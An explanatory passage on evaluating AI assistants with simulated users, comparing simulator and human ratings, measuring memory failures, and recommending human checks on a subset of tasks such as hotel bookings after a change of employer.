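Comparisons between agents that use the same kind of feedback are probably safer to trust than absolute success rates. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), ratings from simulators with detailed user profiles correlated at 0.7 with people's ratings for mathematics tutoring and document writing. Measurements of failures in the agent's memory are safer still. *DyadMem* used fixed histories to measure the gap between having the right memories and having to build them, so an overly helpful simulated user could not skew the results.

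Better simulators can reduce the problem. Tang and colleagues used their sessions with people to build a simulator that left out the correcting fact in 48% of replies, close to the human figure. But their main result hardly depended on the choice of simulator, since missing information spoiled most first plans with either one. Simple instructions may not make a simulator realistic. When Zhou and colleagues told a model how people differed from simulators, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

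They recommend testing agents widely with simulated users, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents rank the same. In the twenty-task test, the human part should include the hotel bookings after the change of employer, because the assistant depends most on what the user chooses to mention in those tasks.
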